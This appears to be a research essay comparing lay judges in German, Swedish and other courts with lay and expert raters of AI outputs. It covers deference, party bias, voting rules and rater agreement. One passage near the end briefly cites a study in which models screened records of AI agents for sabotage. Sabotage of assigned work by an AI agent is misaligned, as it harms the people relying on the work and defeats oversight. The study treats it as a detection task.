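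The presiding judge's behaviour did make a difference. Lay judges were more likely to prevail if they had enough opportunity to state their views and felt that the professionals accepted them. Those who spoke up more often also succeeded more often. Lay judges also seem to have had more success with modest disagreements than with radical ones, since those whose expectations were usually close to the court's decisions reported more influence. Lay judges in two of the courts had significantly less success than those elsewhere.

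These associations are all between a lay judge's own answers, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone who has just won an argument is likely to feel accepted. A person who speaks up often may succeed more because of the practice, or may keep speaking up because it has worked before. In Sweden, researchers have avoided relying on people's accounts of their own influence by comparing cases that different lay judges heard by chance.

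Professional judges generally treat lay judges well, but not always. In Bochum and Frankfurt, 80% of lay judges rated cooperation on their last day in court as good or very good. In the administrative courts, 71% felt the presiding judge had treated them very fairly on their last day, but only 47% said the same of the professional judges over their whole period of service. This suggests that many had met at least one judge who treated them less well.

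A sense of injustice may also prompt lay judges to speak. Administrative lay judges voiced a different opinion more often when they thought the court had treated someone unfairly or was heading for an unjust result. Machura did not find this effect in the criminal courts, so it is unclear how general the effect is. If it holds, lay judges are most active in the cases where an outside view is most useful.

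### Clear cases, persuasion or deference?

Low dissent would not be a concern if most cases were clear. German police, prosecutors and judges all screen cases before trial, and the mixed tribunals, unlike American juries, also hear defendants who confess. In the period Langbein described, the average trial before one professional and two lay judges lasted only about two hours, which suggests that many were simple.

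Screening could account for much of the difference between countries. If half the defendants confessed, and nobody disagreed about those cases, disagreement in the remaining half would be 8–10% rather than 4–5%. But the remaining cases would match the American rate of about a quarter only if at least 80% of the German cases were of this kind. Screening also cannot explain why lay judges succeed more often when the presiding judge lets them speak.

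Similar backgrounds are another possible reason. German lay judges tend to be middle-class, well educated and in their fifties or sixties, so they may see a case much as the professional does. People who resemble the judge disagree less often, but they may be readier to say so when they do. Status characteristics theory predicts this readiness, and the Croatian research recommended narrowing the gap in education and occupational prestige to encourage open disagreement. A bench chosen for its variety might therefore have more disagreements but voice a smaller share of them.

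When lay judges begin with a different view, they may change it for good reasons. The professional might point out that a witness contradicted an earlier statement, or that the law defines robbery more narrowly than the lay judges assumed. Machura reports that lay judges in administrative courts do not vote against the law once the professionals have explained that it is clear. Few people would want them to. Most lay judges are satisfied with the explanations they get. If the explanations are sound, a low rate of final dissent is a sign that deliberation works.

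A lay judge who defers gives way to the professional rather than to the professional's reasons. This can be sensible when the question is what the appeal court is likely to do, which the lay judge cannot check and a professional who has seen fifty appeals can judge better. Deference is much less justified on whether a frightened witness was telling the truth, or how much blame a defendant deserves, because legal training gives the professional no clear advantage there. If lay judges defer on everything, the tribunal loses most of the benefit of having them.

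The evidence suggests that all four explanations, including deference, play a part. The success of a dissent depends partly on how the presiding judge treats the dissenter, and lay judges who are inclined to defer take less part in deliberations or dissent less often. But most German lay judges are not especially deferential, and this inclination was not a major influence overall in either of Machura's studies. Surveys taken afterwards cannot show how much of the remaining agreement came from good arguments, because people who changed their minds may no longer remember what they first thought.

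An AI developer could measure how much lay raters defer to an expert's status rather than being persuaded by the expert's reasons. Lay raters would record their judgment of an answer, read an expert's opinion and reasons, and then judge the answer again. A separate group would do the same, but without being told that an expert had written the reasons. If both groups changed their minds equally often, the reasons would explain the changes. If the raters who knew about the expert changed their minds more often, the difference would show how much they deferred.

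## Does it matter which lay people take part, and does their presence win public acceptance?

German lay judges can only report how much influence they think they have. Swedish courts allow a better test because chance largely decides which lay judges hear which case. If similar cases end differently depending on who sat, then whether or not anyone noticed, the lay judges caused the difference.

### How Swedish parties fill the bench

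In Sweden, one professional judge and three lay judges, called *nämndemän*, try crimes that can lead to prison, and each has an equal vote. Political parties nominate the lay judges, and local councils appoint them for four years in proportion to the parties' local strength. Citizens can put themselves forward, but local party officials control the nominations, as *Let Me Be the Judge* (2023) explains.

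This makes the lay judges representative only in their party affiliations, which are in proportion to the last local election results. In 2010, just 16% of lay judges were under 45, and 46% were over 65.

Lay judges swear not to let their political views influence their decisions, according to the news site The Local. Those interviewed for Jokkala's *En intervjustudie om nämndemän i tingsrätten* disputed that their party affiliation shaped their role. They may well have been sincere, but a lay judge hears each case once, with one set of colleagues, and cannot know how it would have ended with a different set.

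### The Gothenburg study

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, made that comparison using the way the Gothenburg District Court assigns its lay judges. The court schedules them long before anyone knows which cases will come up. Staff group the lay judges into panels of three and send the first panel to the first courtroom, the second to the second, and so on. The lay judges learn which case they have when they arrive.

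The assignment is not fully random, because staff try to mix men and women, ages and parties within a panel, and to give murder and rape cases to panels with some experience. Anwar and colleagues therefore checked whether ten features of the panels, such as party and average age, were related to the defendants and charges they faced. They found a link at the 5% level in two of 40 statistical tests, the number expected by chance.

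The sample contained 956 cases from 2009 to 2012. It included every case with a serious violent charge, such as murder, rape or robbery, and a random selection of cases of unlawful threats and simple assault. Counting each defendant in each case separately gave 1,152 observations. Anwar and colleagues left out defendants who admitted everything, since those cases gave the court little to decide. About 960 observations remained, and roughly 82% of the charges in them ended in conviction.

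They focused on parties far from the political centre, mainly the Sweden Democrats, who oppose immigration, and the Left Party, which has a feminist platform. The table shows how the share of charges ending in conviction changed when a panel included at least one member of either party.

| Party on the panel | Type of case | Change in convictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden Democrats | All | −4 (could be chance) |
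| Sweden Democrats | Defendant has a distinctly Arabic name | +17 |
| Sweden Democrats | Defendant has another name | −9 (could be chance) |
| Sweden Democrats | Defendant is under 21 | +16 |
| Left Party | All | +6 (could be chance) |
| Left Party | At least one female victim | +14 |
| Left Party | No female victim | −1 (could be chance) |

One would expect the effects on defendants with Arabic names and in cases with female victims from the parties' platforms. The effect on young defendants is harder to predict, although the Sweden Democrats stress personal responsibility. None of these effects appear in the overall figures, so a court that checked only whether panels with a Sweden Democrat convicted more often would have concluded that party made no difference.

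Anwar and colleagues also give a figure of 26 points for defendants with Arabic names. That figure matches the difference between the +17 and the −9 in the table, so it measures how differently the two groups of defendants fared. The effect on defendants with Arabic names is 17 points.

The 17-point figure probably depends on around 20 defendants, because a Sweden Democrat sat in only 101 of the observations and about 22% of all defendants had Arabic names. The result is statistically significant, and it held up when Anwar and colleagues controlled for the lay judges' age, sex and experience, the judge, the prosecutor and the defendant's criminal record. But with so few defendants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The Left Party result is more reliable, because the party's members sat in about 230 observations and half of all observations involved a female victim.

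The study also cannot show which lay judges were right, because nobody had an independent measure of how strong the evidence was. Sweden Democrats may have convicted people with Arabic names on weak evidence, or the other lay judges may have been too reluctant to convict them. Either way, a defendant's chance of conviction depended heavily on which lay judges were scheduled to sit that day, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

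### Influence that leaves no dissent

Replacing one Swedish lay judge could change the conviction rate by 14 to 17 percentage points in some kinds of case, even though lay judges rarely dissent openly. Swedish judgments record dissenting opinions. About 8% of the observations had a dissent, and lay judges dissented in roughly 5%. That is close to the 4–5% of cases in which German lay judges said they would have preferred a different outcome, so measuring influence by open disagreement alone would make Swedish lay judges appear to have as little as German ones.

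The two findings are compatible because a lay judge whose vote tips the majority is part of that majority and so does not dissent. Surveys of disagreement with the professional miss this kind of influence. They also miss cases in which the professional and the lay judges agree but would not have agreed if someone else had been sitting.

Lay judges also affected each other's votes. The same person sat with different colleagues in different cases, so Anwar and colleagues could see whether that person's votes changed depending on who else was on the panel. In cases with a female victim, sitting with a Left Party colleague raised the share of charges on which a lay judge voted to convict by 13 percentage points. Sweden Democrats had a similar effect on their colleagues when the defendant had an Arabic name. So did Left Party members, even though their party takes an anti-racist position. Anwar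 and colleagues suggest that the others reacted against the Left Party member and held to their own view more firmly.

A lay judge may vote with the others on the panel because they were persuasive, or may go along with an existing majority to spare everyone a formal dissent. Only persuasion can change a verdict. To separate the two effects, Anwar and colleagues ran a simulation in their 2015 draft. They used the characteristics of each lay judge and case to predict how the judge would have voted without influence from the others, and then added up the predicted votes.

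About 20% of the simulated cases produced a split decision on the verdict, compared with 4% of the real ones, so disagreement was probably several times more common than the judgments suggest. The English title of Jokkala's interview study, "on Paper it Looks as if They All Agree", quotes a lay judge making the same point.

The simulation also indicated that most of the effect on verdicts came from the extra member's own vote. With influence on colleagues removed, a Left Party member still raised convictions in cases with a female victim by 11.6 points, compared with 14.2 when that influence was included. A Sweden Democrat still raised convictions of defendants with Arabic names by 21.7 points, compared with 23.0. These totals differ from those in the table because the simulation counted whether a defendant was convicted of anything and used a smaller sample. A later version of the study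 used another method and estimated that at least 15–30% of the main effects on colleagues' votes reflected something other than a wish for unanimity. The evidence for real persuasion is stronger for the Left Party than for the Sweden Democrats.

The 2015 draft also found that inexperienced lay judges were the most easily influenced. In Germany, by contrast, length of service made no difference to whether a lay judge's dissent succeeded. Both can be true if experience helps lay judges keep their own opinions but not change anyone else's.

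Random assignment shows that the choice of lay judges matters, but not how verdicts would change if professionals decided alone. It compares lay judges with one another, and every panel also had a professional judge. If all lay judges shared an outlook that professionals lacked, exchanging one for another would change nothing, and the study would detect none of their influence.

### Asylum and care for the elderly

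Swedish lay judges also sit in administrative courts, where Martén (2015), in *Political Bias in Court?*, studied asylum appeals. These courts also assign appeals to lay judges more or less at random. They were more likely to reject an appeal when a Sweden Democrat took part, and less likely when a member of the Left Party, the Greens or the Christian Democrats did. This makes the Gothenburg finding more credible, because the results are similar even though the courts and the type of case are different.

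Leijon and Moberg's *Mixed administrative courts* applies the design to appeals by elderly people whose municipality has refused them care. It examines whether the lay judges' parties affect the chance of getting the care, but the abstract does not report the result. The cases are a useful test because they depend less on disputed events than on what society owes people. The law entitles people to a "reasonable standard of living", which municipalities interpret differently. Uppsala University's *Courts as guarantor for an individualized and need based eldercare?* points out that a court can replace the municipality's decision with its own, for example by granting a place in residential care. A lay judge's views on public spending could therefore directly affect what a municipality has to pay for.

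*Kommunalt självstyre och rättighetslagstiftning* (2024) found that the courts overturn 23% of municipal decisions on such care, and that approval rates differ between courts. Those differences alone don't show whether the lay judges' party matters, since some municipalities may make worse decisions than others. Comparing similar appeals assigned by chance to different lay judges in the same court would avoid that problem.

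### Representation and the luck of the draw

The Swedish government has considered choosing some lay judges from outside the political parties. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would reduce bias only if the new lay judges held different views from the current ones. People drawn at random from the population would include some who share the Sweden Democrats' outlook, but they would no longer have a party label to identify them, so bias might be just as large and harder to measure.

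A small panel drawn from a representative pool is also rarely representative itself. If a party supplies a given share of the pool and the court draws three people at random, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the party is

1 − (1 − share)³.

After the 2014 election, the Sweden Democrats had 7% of the council seats in Gothenburg and 15% in Malmö. If the lay judges matched those shares, about 20% of panels in Gothenburg and 39% in Malmö would include a Sweden Democrat, compared with 9% in the study. The pool would accurately represent each city's voters, but whether a defendant faced a panel with a Sweden Democrat would still depend on the day.

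AI developers have a similar problem, because lay raters' backgrounds affect their answers. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people of varied politics and backgrounds to rate how toxic online posts were. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, and more likely to call African American English toxic. This closely resembles the Gothenburg result, since the raters differed most on posts that touched their own attitudes. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries in conversations with 21 language models, and found that the models' ranking could change depending on whose preferences were counted. Both studies predate current AI systems, but their findings are about people, whose attitudes probably still matter.

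Adding raters makes each label more stable, but if the label is decided by majority vote, it also reduces a minority's influence. Suppose 20% of the population would call a certain answer unsafe and the rest would call it safe. With one randomly chosen rater, the answer has a 20% chance of being labeled unsafe. With a majority vote of three raters, the chance falls to about 10%, and with eleven it is about 1%. Whether the larger panel is better depends on whether the minority is mistaken or is, for example, the group that the answer insults.

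A developer could at least find out which situation it is in by recording relevant facts about raters, with their consent, and comparing their labels on particular kinds of answer. Assigning answers to raters at random would make the comparison fair. As in Gothenburg, average agreement across all answers could be high even if one group judged one subject very differently.

### Do citizens make a decision more acceptable?

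Courts include lay people partly in the hope that the public will accept their decisions. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power use it rightfully. Without this belief, authorities have to rely on surveillance and force to make people comply. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) similarly argues that people who reject the way a social media platform removes posts may see no reason to follow its rules.

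Lay participation doesn't guarantee public acceptance. The Local reported criticism in Sweden after two lay judges swung an assault trial towards acquittal. One critic asked whether the lay judge system should stay in place, and called its link to political parties the "most problematic part". That link is meant to make the bench democratic, but it also leads people to doubt the bench's fairness.

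Trust in a court is hard to attribute to its lay members. People who say they trust juries may be expressing trust in their country's courts as a whole, and countries with and without lay judges differ in many other ways. An experiment can avoid both problems by describing the same decision to every participant and changing only who supposedly made it.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, did this with American Facebook users. They showed each participant several decisions on whether a post could stay up, and randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of ordinary users. Each participant judged more than one process, so the results do not depend on some people being more trusting than others.

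Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although research on courts might lead one to expect juries to do best because they are both independent of the company and democratic. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered even more than who had made it. A company that brings in citizens or experts should therefore expect people whose posts it removes to keep objecting.

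The experiment tested reactions to brief descriptions, and participants who read "digital jury" may have imagined a few strangers clicking buttons. Later research on content moderation found that people thought better of juries that were larger, were politically balanced or representative of the country, included members with relevant knowledge, or discussed the case. People rated juries with the best combination of these features about as highly as expert panels. Republicans had less confidence in experts than Democrats did, but still preferred experts to a basic jury.

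These results suggest that the public wants some assurance that lay people are balanced, informed and careful, and does not value them simply for being lay. Most lay people who rate AI answers work alone, without discussing the answers with anyone, so a developer can hardly claim that their votes have the legitimacy of a jury's verdict. Requiring raters to have relevant knowledge may also make them less representative of the public, because the people who pass a knowledge test will differ from those who fail it.

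Public acceptance is also a poor measure of fairness. Defendants with Arabic names would have had good reason to object to Gothenburg's courts even if polls had shown strong public trust in the courts.

### What happens when AI companies ask the public?

Public participation in AI can mean at least three things. A group is represented if people like its members are among those asked. It is heard if those people can raise their own concerns and someone has to consider them. It has power if the company must act on the answer. A Swedish lay judge has a seat because of an election result, speaks in the deliberation and casts a binding vote, and so has all three. A lay rater who picks the better of two answers may represent a group and has a small effect on the model, but cannot say that both answers are bad for a reason the developer has not considered.

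In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an early public exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic had been training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, voted on proposed principles and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a public constitution.

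The constitution written with public input overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But that model was for research, and the exercise had little effect on Anthropic's product. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its chatbot Claude.

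In OpenAI's collective alignment work of August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries judged how a model should answer. OpenAI compared their views with its existing Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which objections to act on and revised some passages.

In both exercises the participants were represented, and to some extent heard, but the company kept the power. In the terms Coyne uses for raters, the participants supplied evidence of what the public thinks but had no authority to settle the matter. This can still help a company, which may learn, for example, that it has overlooked disabled users and easily correct the problem. But high agreement with a company's rules is weak grounds for claiming public consent, because the company chose the questions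 and could have ignored the answers.

Abiri considers this lack of power the central problem. A company that writes its own constitution asks the public to trust it with political choices, and in Abiri's view no private document can draw on the shared life of a political community as law does. Abiri proposes a constitution that citizens would draft through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that developers would have to use for every frontier model in the country. The proposal is presented as a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on written principles works as developers say.

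Written principles would also leave much undecided. Abiri acknowledges that even public principles do little to explain why a model gave a particular answer. People may support a principle such as "be impartial" but disagree about which answers are impartial. If Pan and colleagues' result carries over to AI, many people will judge the arrangement by whether they like the answers, however democratically the principles were drafted.

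Who takes part would also matter much more if the public had real power. An unrepresentative group that only advises a company may do little harm, because the company can disregard it. The Sweden Democrats and Left Party members in Gothenburg affected other people's lives because their votes counted. Before letting a citizens' panel make binding decisions, a developer would need to settle how to choose its members, how many should decide each question, and how someone harmed by an unlucky draw of members could appeal.

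## How do voting rules and procedure change the influence of lay members?

Lay members have power only if their colleagues need their votes, which depends on how many votes a decision requires and whose votes it must include. Two lay judges who sit with one professional can decide a case without the professional's vote, but two who sit with three professionals may be unable to decide anything.

### What each court needs for a conviction

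German criminal courts need a two-thirds majority to convict. In the lower criminal court, that means two votes out of three, so the two lay judges can outvote the professional. Some more serious cases go to a chamber of three professionals and two lay judges, where a conviction takes four votes out of five. Machura points out that the three professionals cannot convict there if both lay judges vote against it. The lay judges, in turn, need the votes of at least two professionals to convict.

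German administrative courts also seat three professionals with two lay judges, but need only a simple majority. The professionals can supply all three votes, so the two lay judges cannot block a decision on their own, although they could block a conviction in a criminal court.

Japan and Taiwan use a concurrence rule, under which a decision needs support from both the lay and the professional members. In Japan, where six citizens sit with three professionals, a conviction needs five of the nine votes, and Hans and colleagues note that the majority must include at least one professional. Any five votes must also include at least two citizens, so neither group can convict alone. Acquittal is easier for the citizens, because five of them can prevent a conviction by voting against it, while even all six need a professional to join them to convict.

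Taiwan has the same mix of members. Its Citizen Judges Act of 2020 requires six of nine votes for a conviction, including at least one professional and one citizen, so four citizens can block a conviction. Under an earlier proposal, which Hans described in 2012, citizens would have watched the trial and told the judges what they thought, but would not have voted.

Jury verdicts in Korea are still only advisory, although a review committee recommended after five years of monitoring that judges should normally have to accept them. The Supreme Court also favoured deference to juries. Judges and juries already agree in more than nine cases out of ten, so the recommended change would matter mainly in the few cases where the jury wants to acquit and the judge does not.

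Separate juries decide without the judge, and American ones must be unanimous in serious criminal cases, so a single juror can prevent a verdict. The first Argentine provinces to adopt juries did not require unanimity, largely because they expected many hung juries. The early trials went well enough that later provinces required it. In Argentina, a defendant also goes free if a second jury hangs.

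| Court | Members who vote | Needed to convict | Can lay members convict alone? | Can professionals convict alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower criminal court | 1 professional, 2 lay | 2 of 3 | Yes | No |
| Germany, larger criminal chamber | 3 professional, 2 lay | 4 of 5 | No | No |
| Japan | 3 professional, 6 lay | 5 of 9, with at least 1 professional | No | No |
| Taiwan | 3 professional, 6 lay | 6 of 9, with at least 1 from each group | No | No |
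| Korea | Professionals only; the jury advises | Decision of the court | No | Yes |
| United States, serious crimes | Jurors only | All jurors | Yes | No |

### Lay majorities and the order of voting

Machura, citing research by Casper and Zeisel and by Rennig, considers it proven that lay judges have more influence when they outnumber the professionals, and that they need a clear majority to have the most influence. Where lay judges are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can decide among themselves. But courts with different benches also hear different kinds of cases, so the number of lay seats may not explain the whole difference in influence.

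In the Argentine province of Córdoba, eight citizens sit with three professionals, but the presiding judge votes only if the other ten are tied, so in most cases citizens outnumber the voting professionals eight to two. Lay members can also outvote professionals in the mixed courts that replaced Norway's juries, which gave their last verdict in 2019. Norwegian judges and prosecutors argue that the country's social equality makes citizens willing to speak up, but there is no evidence of how often lay members outvote the professionals.

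Adding a professional to the bench doesn't always change what the lay judges can block. A German prosecutor can ask for a second professional in the lower criminal court, and Machura reports a suspicion that some do so because they fear the lay judges' influence. With two professionals and two lay judges, a conviction needs three votes, so the lay judges can no longer convict alone. But the professionals still need one lay judge to vote with them. The second professional can therefore help a prosecutor worried about acquittals only by taking part in the discussion.

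Germany also requires lay judges to vote before the professionals, except for any judge assigned to report on the case, who votes first. A lay judge who votes before the presiding judge cannot copy that judge's vote. Some presiding judges follow the rule routinely, but formal votes are rare, and Machura cites a study of administrative courts that found none. Even when the court does vote, voting first comes too late to keep the lay judges' views independent, because they have usually heard the professional's opinion throughout the deliberation.

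Voting early can make deliberation less thorough. Hans and colleagues describe two styles of jury deliberation. In one, jurors vote at once, then form camps and defend their positions. In the other, they go through the evidence before voting, which tends to bring out more of the facts they remember and to produce fewer hung juries. A court could get much of the benefits of both styles if members privately wrote down a first opinion and nobody saw the notes until the discussion was over.

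A lawyer without a vote can still influence a lay decision by helping to write the reasons for it. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that defendants must be able to understand the verdict. Spanish juries must give reasons, and a legally trained clerk may help write them or advise on the law. The clerk's proper role has been controversial.

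### England's abandoned mixed tribunal

In 2025 a review by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson recommended mixed tribunals for many of the cases that juries now try in England and Wales. A judge and two lay magistrates would replace the jury where the likely sentence was three years or less, according to the legal reform charity JUSTICE. The German lower criminal court uses the same mix. Leveson also recommended that a judge alone should try some serious and complex cases, such as fraud.

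The government kept the three-year limit but left out the magistrates. Its Courts and Tribunals Bill, introduced in February 2026, would have created a "bench division" of the Crown Court in which judges sat alone. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, the minister introducing the plan cited the expectation in Leveson's review that trials would be at least 20% shorter. In a later debate, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5*, an opponent cited an Institute for Government estimate that the change might save only 1.5–2.5% of Crown Court time. Both figures could be right. If the affected trials took up a tenth of the court's time, making them 20% shorter would save 2% of it.

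The government dropped the bench division in October. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced that judges would sit alone only in technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reported that Parliament's Justice Committee had complained that the government gave too little concrete evidence of the time savings. Ministers did not return to Leveson's mixed bench, so the cases it would have heard stay with juries unless they go to the magistrates.

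Magistrates will probably hear more cases. Under the bill, defendants charged with offences that either magistrates or a jury can try would lose their right to choose a jury, and the courts would choose instead. The government could also raise the longest sentence magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18 or 24. Citizens would still decide many of the cases taken from juries, but as trained volunteers rather than randomly drawn jurors.

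There may be too few of these volunteers. England and Wales had about 15,000 magistrates in 2025, and the committee called the target of 21,000 by 2029 unrealistic, though the government says it is on track to meet it. The bill is not yet law. The UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page shows that it reached report stage in the House of Lords, where members debate detailed changes, on 1 December 2026.

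### Should one objection be enough?

Requiring two people to agree reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose two reviewers check a chatbot's answers before the developer uses them. Each wrongly objects to 10% of the acceptable answers and misses 20% of the bad ones, and their errors are independent.

If the developer blocks an answer only when both reviewers object, it blocks 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of acceptable answers but misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of bad ones, because a bad answer gets through whenever either reviewer misses it. If one objection is enough, the developer blocks 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of acceptable answers and misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad.

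| Rule | Acceptable answers blocked | Bad answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 95 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Both must object | about 10 (1%) | 18 (36%) |
| Either can object | about 181 (19%) | 2 (4%) |
| A third, equally good reviewer settles disagreements | about 27 (2.8%) | about 5 (10.4%) |

Letting either reviewer's objection block an answer stops 171 more acceptable answers and catches 16 more bad ones than requiring both to object. That rule is better if missing a bad answer does more harm than blocking about eleven acceptable ones, which is plausible for instructions for making a weapon but not for a slightly rude joke. Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements blocks fewer acceptable answers and catches more bad ones than using a single reviewer, and the third would need to read only the 187 or so answers on which the first two disagreed.

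These gains shrink if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer still objects to 10% of acceptable answers and misses 20% of bad ones, but both object to the same 6% of acceptable answers and miss the same 12% of bad ones. Requiring both objections then gives 6% false alarms and 28% misses, while accepting either objection gives 14% false alarms and 12% misses. If their mistakes were identical, every rule in the table would give the same result as a single reviewer.

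A concurrence rule, which requires both lay and professional support for a conviction, works like the rule that both must object. The American trials of 2000–2001 give an idea of how much it could matter, without assuming that judges and juries err independently. If a conviction had needed the judge's support as well as the jury's, the conviction rate would have fallen from 68% to 62%. If either had been enough, it would have risen to 87%. The stricter rule would have spared some innocent defendants and freed some guilty ones, in unknown proportions. Citizens might also be readier to convict if they knew that a professional had to agree, which would cancel some of the protection for defendants.

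### When should lay members outvote an expert?

Equal votes make sense for equally accurate people. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how to weight the votes of people who differ in accuracy. If a person is right with probability p, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

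The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their vote is no better than a coin toss. In this simple form, the rule assumes that errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

If votes are weighted by the log odds of being right, an expert who is right 85% of the time has a weight of ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, and a lay member who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. It should therefore take three lay members who agree, with a combined weight of 2.54, to overrule the expert, since two have a combined weight of only 1.69.

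When two lay members both disagree with the expert, they are right slightly less than half the time. The expert is right and both lay members are wrong in 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7.65% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 7.35%. With three lay members, the figures are 2.3% and 5.1%, so when all three disagree with the expert, they are right more than two-thirds of the time.

A panel of one expert and two lay members that decides by simple majority is therefore right in 84.7% of cases, no better than the expert alone at 85%. Adding more lay members can help if the voting rule accounts for the expert's greater accuracy. With three lay members who can overrule the expert only when unanimous, accuracy rises to 87.9%. With five lay members, at least four of whom must disagree with the expert to overrule the decision, it rises to 90.3%.

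The German lower criminal court has this panel of three, but the calculation is a poor argument against letting its two lay judges outvote the professional. If the lay judges' accuracy were 71% instead of 70%, they should overrule the professional when they agree with each other, and nobody can measure judges that precisely. The right weights are also probably different for questions of law and questions of fact.

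Japan's rule is also close to the balance point. At the same accuracies, three professionals have a combined weight of 5.20 and six citizens 5.08, so the two groups are almost evenly matched when all the professionals vote one way and all the citizens vote the other. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal has a good reason to let the professionals block a conviction in that case. But the calculation treats the three professionals as independent, and judges with similar training who work together every week may not be.

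### Why extra votes may add nothing

If one lay member of the three-person panel always copies the other, the two outvote the expert in every disagreement. The panel is then right in only 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the expert alone. If a lay member always copies the expert instead, the expert's view always wins, so the panel is also right in 85% of cases. This may be closer to what happens in a court where lay judges defer to the professional, and the lay votes then neither improve nor reduce the panel's accuracy.

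Larger groups have the same problem. A majority of eleven independent lay members, each right 70% of the time, would be right in 92% of cases. But suppose one case in five is so misleading that every lay member gets it wrong. Each member could still be right 70% of the time overall by doing well on the rest, but a majority of any size could be right in at most 80% of cases, which is worse than a single expert who is right in 85%.

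Professionals can copy one another too. Machura writes that junior judges in Germany depend on the presiding judge for their careers, and that an authoritarian presiding judge can silence them. The three professional votes in a large chamber may then carry little more information than one.

Similar limits appear when AI models discuss a question. In September 2026, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a simulated chat room (*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*). Each model first answered alone, then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to try to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of discs in a jar, rated 100 research papers that human reviewers had accepted or rejected, looked for sabotage in 50 records of AI agents at work, and forecast 44 results at the football World Cup.

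In all four tasks, a group's consensus after discussion was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. But in three of the four, the best model's own answers were more accurate than the group's consensus. In the sabotage task, the best model had no clear advantage over the group. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups made from three copies of one model on the jars and papers tasks, and discussion produced no clear improvement.

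The best model changed with the task, so a developer could not have relied on just one. Google's model did best on the jars and the football but worst on sabotage, while Anthropic's did best on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that discussion among different models is useful when nobody knows in advance which is the expert. A developer with a record of how each model had done on similar questions could weight their answers instead. All three models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

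After discussing the sabotage records, each model gave a new rating of its own, but 417 of these 447 ratings repeated the one the model's group had agreed on. Three matching answers at that stage therefore provide little more evidence than one. A developer who wants to weight the members' views separately should use the answers they gave before the discussion.

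## Where do lay raters and experts differ when they judge AI outputs?

The best voting rule depends on how accurate each group is, which varies with what the group is judging. Most people can tell which of two chatbot answers is easier to follow, but far fewer can tell that the clearer answer leaves out a dangerous side effect. A developer therefore needs to know on which questions lay raters and experts differ, and a single figure for their overall agreement would be of little use.

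### Emotional support

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a group of crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. People wrote the replies, so the study shows how well lay raters recognise good support but doesn't test how they judge AI answers.

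The raters answered 21 questions, such as how much the reply validated the speaker's emotions. Median agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

The two groups differed most strikingly over dismissive replies. In 48% of the conversations where the experts called the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the speaker's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. For example, when one helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts found the reply dismissive because it treated the speaker's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others saw validation, understanding or an invitation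 to say more.

The 48% overstates how often individual crowdworkers erred, because a conversation counted if even one of its raters, typically three, made the error. If they erred independently, an individual error rate of about 20% would produce roughly this figure (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%), and a majority vote would roughly halve that error rate. But the crowd's averaged ratings still fell short of the experts', which suggests that crowdworkers often made the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues think the crowdworkers may have given helpers credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the helpers' words.

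For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood and cared for they felt. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the people seeking support may simply have rated generously. Still, the person who received a reply is the best authority on whether it made them feel understood, though a reply can do that without being good for them.

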